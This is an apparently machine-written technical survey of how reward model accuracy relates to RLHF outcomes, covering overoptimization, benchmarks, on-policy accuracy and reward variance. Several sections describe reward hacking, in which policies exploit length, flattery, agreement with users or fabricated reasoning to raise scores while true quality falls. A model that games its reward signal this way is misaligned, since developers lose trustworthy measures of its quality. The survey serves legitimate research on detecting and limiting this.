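# How reward model accuracy limits the benefit of robustness methods in RLHF

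## Reward models and why optimizing them goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally use the reward model's scores to train the language model further. OpenAI established this three-step procedure with InstructGPT in 2022, and the release of ChatGPT made it widely known.

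RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. Developers also train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code works, so those tasks don't need a learned reward model. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), points out that automatic checks capture only a narrow notion of quality. Training for helpfulness, tone and safety still depends on human preferences, and therefore on a reward model that approximates them.

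### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. GPT-4's answer was preferred. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one comparison, and a reward model learns from many thousands of them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one.

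The language model produces so many responses during training that having people judge them all would be too expensive, which is the reason *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives for using a reward model. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response.

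The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimize the average, over all comparisons, of

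loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the user's actual choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training step would push the scores towards the right order almost three times as hard. As Lambert notes, only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own, and adding 10 to both scores would change nothing.

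The label also doesn't record the reason for the preference. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more careful than the other one, and a reward model could fit this comparison equally well by rewarding any of those features. Only other comparisons, where the features don't all appear in the same answer, can show which feature people were responding to.

### From scores to a trained model

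The language model under training is the policy, and the model it started from is the reference policy. In each round the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The usual objective is to maximize

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

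The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log of the policy's probability for the response minus the log of the reference policy's probability. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A larger coefficient β penalizes the same divergence more heavily.

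This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(r / β)

In the South African example, suppose the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability and the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. At β = 1 the trained policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, and at β = 0.2 more than 99%. If the reference policy gave that answer only 1% of the time, training would raise it to just under 3% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 0.2. A small β therefore lets a high score make a rare response much more likely, which is desirable if the score is right. Some practitioners set β very low. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

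Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to optimize against a score and requires no further training. The reference model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used in practice. Researchers also like it because N alone sets the strength of the optimization, and they can calculate the resulting KL divergence directly as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

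### Pairwise accuracy

Developers usually measure a reward model by its pairwise accuracy. They set aside some response pairs before training, then calculate the share in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. Random guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The reward model is correct on the South African pair whether the gap between the two scores is 0.01 or 10. Best-of-N also depends only on order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant, which is numerically wrong for every response but does no harm.

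Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested. When Bai and colleagues tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. This is a problem because RLHF moves the model towards high-scoring responses.

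### Why high scores deserve suspicion

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Selecting high-scoring responses favors both kinds, so overrated responses are more common among those selected than among responses in general, even if the reward model's errors are random and average out to zero.

We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple case, where true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the score equals true quality plus independent normal noise of the same size. This reward model has a pairwise accuracy of exactly 75%. If we draw 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average 2.5 above the mean but its true quality is only 1.25 above, so half of the apparent gain is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula. Apart from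 any error common to all candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by (1 − h²) × s × κ, where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, one for each candidate. The paper identifies this as the "optimizer's curse", which Smith and Winkler described in 2006.

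Random noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection but is fairly harmless, because the selected response is still better than average and more selection still helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that under such assumptions true quality must keep rising with the score. Quality can fall only if the errors are concentrated among the responses that optimization moves toward.

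*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how optimizing a reward model goes wrong. A prompt has three possible responses with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference policy produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model's score mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature. It ranks the two common responses correctly, but the rare response, which might be a long, flattering answer that names the wrong president, has so much of the irrelevant feature that it gets the highest score.

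Of the pairs of different responses sampled from the reference policy, 92% consist of the two common responses. The reward model ranks all of these pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 92%. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model gives the following results.

| N | Chance that the flawed response is in the sample | Average true quality of the response kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
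| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

At N = 4 the reward model helps, because it usually picks the better of the two common responses. As N grows, the sample becomes more likely to contain the flawed response, which wins whenever it appears. At N = 100 the user would be much better off without the reward model, even though its accuracy on ordinary responses is still 92%.

Collecting more ordinary comparisons would not expose this problem quickly, because the flawed response hardly ever appears in them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example from a different setting, choosing a treatment from historical data. A fitted line predicts past outcomes with an arbitrarily small average error, yet it recommends an extreme treatment whose actual benefit is zero. As Liu and colleagues put it for RLHF, the error that matters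 is the one at the response that optimization selects. A low average error over the training comparisons does not bound that error.

Length is the best-known irrelevant feature that affects real reward models' scores. People tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better. Training the policy then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. They report seeing optimized InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers when short ones would have been preferable. Flattery works in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists agreement with the user's opinions,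 verbosity, and fabricated reasoning as typical ways a policy's score diverges from its quality.

A polished answer can also mislead a reward model. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of not knowing. The other was fluent and detailed, but it gave the total number of electors as 270 and the votes needed to win as at least 250, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. The reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. Researchers had written it by hand, and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models, which may explain the mistake. But reinforcement learning also produces text unlike the training data, and when that text includes a false answer that the reward model favours, training will reinforce it.

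Overoptimization is the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Many papers call this reward hacking, though *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reserves that name for the wider class of behaviour that earns a high score in a way the developer would not endorse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines overoptimization for methods such as best-of-N. It occurs when, beyond some strength of optimization, expected true quality is lower than it was at that strength, even as the expected score and the KL divergence keep increasing.

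Gao and colleagues measured the pattern systematically, and it still appears with newer reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-N accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems first rose and then fell as N increased. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, a stricter outside measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%.

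There is some disagreement about how general the pattern is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* presents decline as the eventual result of training too long against any flawed score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that an imperfect score does not guarantee any particular curve. The examples above support this, because a constant offset does no harm and some kinds of independent noise only slow improvement. A developer who knows only that the reward model makes mistakes cannot tell whether training will encounter them.

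### Gold reward models

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality that is separate from the reward model's score. Researchers would need a great many human labels at every stage of training to detect small changes reliably, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead of human judges. Most later experiments on robustness methods copy their design.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a small reward model, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N, and tracked the gold score as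 they went. Because gold scores take very little compute, they could test values of N up to 60,000.

The design measures only the gap between the small reward model and the gold one, not the gap between the gold model and people, an omission that Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that merely appears to do what they wanted, and a reward model trained on their choices will do the same. If flattery raises both the small model's score and the gold score, the experiment counts it as an improvement. Both models also belong to the GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The gold model's labels are also cleaner than human ones because they are always consistent, whereas annotators often disagree.

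Bai and colleagues tried a design without a gold model. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, with higher scores from the model used for training. This design keeps human labels, but Bai and colleagues warn that both reward models could be wrong about the same responses, in which case their scores would agree and the error would go unnoticed. A more rigorous test is to have people compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training, which is slow and expensive.

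### Protection or a better reward model

*From Curiosity to Caution* divides earlier remedies for reward hacking into those that improve the reward model and those that steer selection towards responses similar to the ones it was trained on. The second approach belongs to a larger family of robustness methods, which includes the KL penalty, ensembles of reward models, and pessimism, which lowers a score in proportion to its uncertainty. Anyone with a reward model of a given accuracy has to decide how much of this protection is worth having and when working on the reward model would do more good.

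Improving the reward model can make robustness methods less useful because these methods cannot measure a response's true quality. They rely on warning signs, such as a response being unlike the training data. An excellent new answer can show the same signs as a bad one, so the methods lower the reward for both. As the reward model improves, there are fewer overrated responses to guard against, but good answers are still penalized. A robustness method applied at the same strength can then do more harm than good.

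Better reward models and robustness methods can also work together, because a better reward model still makes mistakes. In a simulation with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model over several rounds. Overoptimization shrank as the reward model came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. A light penalty may contain the remaining errors with little downside.

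## Measuring how accurate a reward model is for training

Before choosing a robustness method, a developer needs to know how often the reward model misjudges the responses it will score during training. Published accuracy figures rarely show this, because they depend on which responses the testers compared. Training with a reward model that has high published accuracy can still produce a poor policy.

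### Three measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the most common measure. It ignores how far apart the two answers' scores are and counts every mistake equally, whether the reward model misorders two nearly identical answers or scores a dangerous answer above a good one.

Another measure tests whether the reward model can pick the best response from several. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and it succeeds only if it gives the correct one the highest score. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on these prompts, compared with 50% when there are only two responses, which leaves more room to tell good reward models apart.

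Best-of-four accuracy is lower than pairwise accuracy because the reward model must score the right answer above three wrong answers instead of one. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a reward model with 80% pairwise accuracy would pick the right answer out of four about 61% of the time. Comparing one model's pairwise accuracy with another's best-of-four accuracy is therefore misleading.

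The best-of-four format is closer to best-of-N sampling, where one overrated response is enough to spoil the result. But it compares the best response with only three others, so it is little guide to N = 100, and it still ignores how far apart the scores are. One part of RewardBench 2 does measure score gaps, using questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would train the policy to answer "red" every time.

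Mean squared error, the average squared difference between a response's score and its true quality, does take size into account. Its square root, ε, is the root-mean-square reward error. Calculating it requires a number for true quality, which human comparisons don't supply, so researchers usually need a gold reward model. Mean squared error also penalizes differences that don't affect training. If two responses to the same prompt have true quality 0 and 1, a reward model that scores them 10 and 11 has an error of 100 but would train the policy well. One that scores them 0.6 and 0.5 has an error of only 0.3 but would train the policy to prefer the worse response. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true values fixes this example by reducing the first error to zero while leaving the second at 0.3.

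None of the three reveals much about responses that rarely appear in the test.

### Benchmark responses and the policy's own responses

Benchmarks contain responses from many language models, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to prompts in the training set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this difference matters.

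One experiment used five reward models trained for a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward model. The five differed only in their training comparisons. One learned entirely from pairs of the policy's own responses, another entirely from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models, and the remaining three from mixtures of the two.

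The reward model trained on UltraFeedback reached 76.2% accuracy on UltraFeedback responses but only 58.7% on the policy's own. The one trained on the policy's responses reached 63.0% on UltraFeedback and 66.0% on the policy's responses. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would choose the first model because it scores 13 points higher there, although it is 7 points less accurate on the responses it would score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

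They measured on-policy accuracy only for the initial policy. The policy changes during training, and accuracy can change with it, so a single measurement at the start isn't enough.

### Estimating on-policy accuracy

A developer can estimate on-policy accuracy with a short pilot run and some fresh labels:

1. Train the policy briefly with little or no protection, and save a checkpoint at several values of KL divergence from the reference policy, including zero.
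2. Draw a few hundred prompts from the set that the real training run will use, leaving out any that appeared in the reward model's own training data.
3. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from every checkpoint, and record the reward model's score for each one.
4. Pick pairs of responses at random within each prompt and checkpoint. Ask people, or a judge much stronger than the reward model, which response is better, without showing them the scores.
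5. Have a second person label some of the pairs again, because disagreement between labelers limits the accuracy that even a perfect reward model could show.
6. Calculate the share of pairs in which the reward model agrees with the label, separately for each checkpoint.

The number of labels determines how small a change the developer can detect. If measured accuracy is 70%, 400 pairs give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 66% or 74%. With 1,000 pairs at each of two checkpoints, a fall of 5 points is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is enough to take seriously. Pairs from the same prompt carry less information than pairs from different prompts, so it is better to add new prompts than more pairs per prompt.

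Pairs of responses from a single checkpoint can miss a reward model error that already affects all of the policy's responses. If the policy always flatters the user, both responses in a pair will be flattering, and the reward model may still rank them correctly on other grounds. Some of the labeled pairs should therefore combine a response from a late checkpoint with one from an early checkpoint. If the reward model prefers the late responses much more often than the labelers do, the policy has learned to produce something that the reward model overrates.

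This procedure takes far more work than looking up a benchmark score, and it would be unnecessary if benchmark scores predicted the result of training.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the result of training

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in best-of-N sampling quite well. Malik and colleagues used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They deliberately used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model mattered less.

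The results for reinforcement learning were very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on their tests. The table gives the range of results for each group of reward models. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they cannot be compared with each other.

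| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage and prompts, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

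The benchmark identified the very bad reward models but did not help distinguish among the nine in the first row. Their scores differed by 19 points, while the policies trained with them differed by barely one. The correlation between reward model scores and policy performance, calculated from the published figures, is slightly negative (−0.26). The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

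The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet PPO barely improved the policy when it used them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 are built on the same base model, so even a small difference in lineage seems to matter. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced their own accuracy benchmark with others. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, rather than downloading the finished reward model.

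Accuracy above 50 on this benchmark may still be useful, despite the flat results in the first row. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout and reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so damage that a less accurate reward model might do later in training would not show up in their results. The results show that several reward models can support the same moderate improvement when optimization is limited, but they don't show what would happen with more optimization.

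### Matching the benchmark to the goal

Part of the problem may be that general benchmarks test the wrong things. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark meant to predict how well a trained policy will handle cultural questions in several languages. Its 8,576 prompts cover ten cultures, and each comes with one culturally appropriate response and several inappropriate ones. The paper compares CARB with M-RewardBench, a translation of an older general benchmark.

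One experiment used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' cultural performance (r² below 0.1), and the relationship was not statistically significant. Scores on CARB explained more than 60% of the variation.

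Both comparisons used the same reward models and training, and differed only in the benchmark. This suggests that a developer should test a reward model on the kind of task that the policy will face. But much of the variation remained unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues had designed the benchmark they were testing. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim for individual users' preferences in *Personalized RewardBench*, reporting that their benchmark predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier personalization benchmarks do. Even the best reward model they tested was right only 76% of the time.

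### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right response because of a feature that will mislead it later. This is hard to see in an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number. Generative reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict, so researchers can inspect that explanation.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to read. A policy trained on that judgment could learn to use more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

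Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues had a strong model, Gemini-3-Pro, compare the reward models' explanations with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an explanation that missed the real reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. They then counted a verdict as correct only if its explanation was also correct. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 0.22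 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

Those high correlations deserve some caution because they rest on a handful of reward models, including some that Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give the right reasons. The measure is also less reliable when two reward models have similar scores. Further training on verdicts alone lowered Qwen3-14B's stricter score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the policy trained with it did slightly better, at 59.4 instead of 59.1. Gemini-3-Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the score partly measures agreement with Gemini-3-Pro. Still, the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B clearly shows that equally accurate reward models can behave very differently in training.

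### The accuracy paradox of 2024

Some earlier experiments had suggested that too much accuracy could be harmful. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Each size had fewer than a billion parameters. They varied the accuracy of the reward models by changing how much they trained them. Accuracy ran from 64% to 77% for judging factual correctness, from 49% to 69% for relevance, and from 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

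Chen and colleagues suggested that very accurate reward models made the policy overfit, but their evidence is weak. They scored the policies with three other reward models, which were between 70% and 78% accurate. These were barely more accurate than the best reward models they tested, so they could give a policy a lower score even when it had improved. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one reward model architecture.

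Later researchers still accept that the most accurate reward model need not give the best policy, but their results do not support aiming for moderate accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that, among well-matched reward models, policy performance levelled off at the highest accuracies rather than declining. Razin and colleagues cite the paradox as one of the findings that led them to look for a property besides accuracy that makes a reward model useful, and they identified the spread of its scores as one.

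### Correct rankings with too little spread

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one good and one bad, and the policy gives each half the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%.

Reinforcement learning depends on each response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. With the first reward model the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. With the second they are +0.5 and −0.5. In the simplest mathematical model of training, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that controls how likely the response is. The logit changes at a rate equal to

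(the response's current probability) × (its advantage)

The first reward model therefore changes the policy 100 times more slowly than the second. A KL penalty makes the difference worse because it limits how far the policy will ever move. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the good response 52.5% of the time under the first reward model and more than 99.99% of the time under the second.

Razin and colleagues call the relevant quantity reward variance. It is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the policy gives to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

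(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. In the example, the first reward model's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 22 times longer. The actual time can be longer still, and here it is 100 times longer. The proof shows that a small variance makes the slope of the training objective small and keeps it from increasing quickly, so the policy cannot soon leave the flat region.

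Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided that the inaccurate model gives one truly good response a much higher score than everything else. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses that one policy tends to produce and nearly equal scores to those of another.

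Multiplying all the scores by 100 would solve the two-response example. GRPO usually does something similar by dividing the advantages for each prompt by their standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in the scores. Rescaling helps less when a reward model separates some responses widely but not the ones the policy usually gives. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so differences in variance between the models reflect how well each one separates the policy's responses.

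The Pythia experiment also included a sixth reward model, made by compressing the gold reward model's scores without changing their order. It had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models with an on-policy accuracy of around 65%. During the first couple of passes through the data, some of the imperfect reward models worked better than the gold reward model. They lost this advantage with longer training, as the true quality of the policies trained with them leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

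After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality, and on-policy accuracy correlated at −0.28. An average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because the set of reward models was small and included a perfectly accurate one that Razin and colleagues had deliberately made slow.

A second experiment showed that high reward variance does not make up for low accuracy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. One of these, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most. But because it was inaccurate, true quality did not rise correspondingly. They also found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reach a given level of true quality with less KL divergence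 from the initial policy.

Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which needs only the order of the scores. PPO also depends on the size of the scores, which explains some of the difference between the two methods in the RewardBench 2 results.

### Errors that help and errors that don't matter

The other explanation for the weak correlations is that accuracy counts mistakes that have no effect on training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to how they affect the growth of true quality. This classification follows from the rule above, in which a response's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

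The familiar harmful error is giving a bad response the highest score, so that the policy learns to produce it. Giving a bad response a middling score can also do harm. If the response is common and scores above the policy's average, its probability rises at first, and the policy may keep producing it for a long time before shifting to a better one.

An error is usually benign if the response's score is below the policy's average. Suppose the average score is 0.5 and a poor response that deserves 0.3 gets 0.1. Its advantage is negative with either score, so training still makes it less likely. Errors on very rare responses are also benign, because such responses have little effect on training.

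This second kind of benign error can become harmful if training runs long enough. In Section 1's example, a flawed response that appeared 2% of the time was harmless in small samples but disastrous at N = 100. Similarly, the guarantee in the theorem by Shang and colleagues holds only if the response is rare enough at the start of training, and the maximum initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time.

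Beneficial errors are more surprising. Suppose the best response to a prompt has true quality 1 and appears 1% of the time, a mediocre one has quality 0.8 and appears 30% of the time, and everything else has quality −1. The average quality is −0.44. With perfectly accurate scores, the mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 and the best response's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The mediocre response's logit grows 26 times faster, so that response soon has almost all of the probability. The average is then close to 0.8, and improvement nearly stops because the best response has little advantage over the average and almost no probability.

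If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, so training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily large. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and no similarity between responses. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning the mediocre response may help the model learn the best one.

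They found signs of the same effect when they trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting with a verb and meeting another condition. When one instruction was much easier and the reward gave half credit for each, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. Giving credit only for following both could lead it to learn both. In some cases, though, half credit worked when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

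### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to adjust the usual accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt. A test example counts as correct if

highest rejected score < max(preferred response's score, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's average score is 0.5, the preferred response scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.3. This is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would discourage both responses. If the rejected response scored 0.7, it would be a mistake under both measures. Estimating the policy's average score requires some samples from the policy, but this takes little compute compared with a training run.

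The experiments used four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained with 13 reward models, and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually came closer to the best reward model's improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. The results were similar with another dataset, another gold reward model and a GPT model as the judge.

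Accuracy still predicted improvement poorly, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently improve the predictions. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts, which supports testing reward models on the prompts the policy will be trained on.

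Harm-aware accuracy also misses cases where the reward model discourages a good response. If the preferred response in the example is excellent, scoring it 0.2 is a serious mistake because training will make it less likely. The measure doesn't count this as an error because it covers only whether a rejected response might be encouraged. A developer considering pessimism or another robustness method needs to know about these mistakes because those methods can add more of them. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore better used alongside ordinary accuracy than in place of it.

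### What to record

No single number reliably predicts how well a reward model will train a policy. A developer can judge this much better from three measurements, all based on the responses sampled in the pilot run.

The record should start with the reward model's on-policy accuracy at each checkpoint. It should also include the number of labeled pairs and how often the labelers agreed with each other. An accuracy of 70% means something quite different if the labelers agree 75% of the time than if they agree 95%.

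Measuring the spread of scores within a prompt requires no labels. The developer calculates the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt's 16 responses and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores, so that the result doesn't depend on the units. The number of prompts with almost no spread is worth recording along with the average, since the policy will learn little from those prompts. Low spread with good accuracy suggests that training will be slow, but high spread with poor accuracy is more dangerous because the policy will change quickly, possibly in the wrong direction.

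Measuring accuracy among the highest-scored responses, where Bai and colleagues saw it fall, requires additional labels. For each prompt, labelers can compare the two highest-scored responses, then compare the top one with a response chosen at random. Repeating the second comparison with the best of 4, 16 and 64 samples shows whether stronger selection still helps. If the top response beats a random one less often as the number of samples grows, the reward model is giving its highest scores to the wrong responses, even if its overall accuracy looks good.

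## Estimating how much improvement that accuracy allows

A reward model with 80% on-policy accuracy misorders one pair of responses in five. Random errors cause a modest loss that is easy to calculate, but errors concentrated on the responses that optimization moves toward can cause a loss several times larger, which no method can prevent past a certain point.

### Improvement when errors are random

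A simple model gives a rough conversion from accuracy to improvement. It is an illustration, and real reward models will depart from it. Suppose that the true quality of the responses to a prompt is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score equals quality plus an independent normal error with the same spread for every response. If c is the correlation between score and quality, then

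pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c) / π

Across pairs of responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation c. The formula gives the chance that two normal variables with that correlation have the same sign. In Section 1's example, the error was as large as the variation in quality, so c was 0.71 and accuracy was 75%.

Best-of-N raises average quality by c × κ, where κ is again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.77 for N = 16 and 3.24 for N = 1,000). The gains below are in standard deviations of true quality.

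| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation c | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 3.08 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 3.24 |

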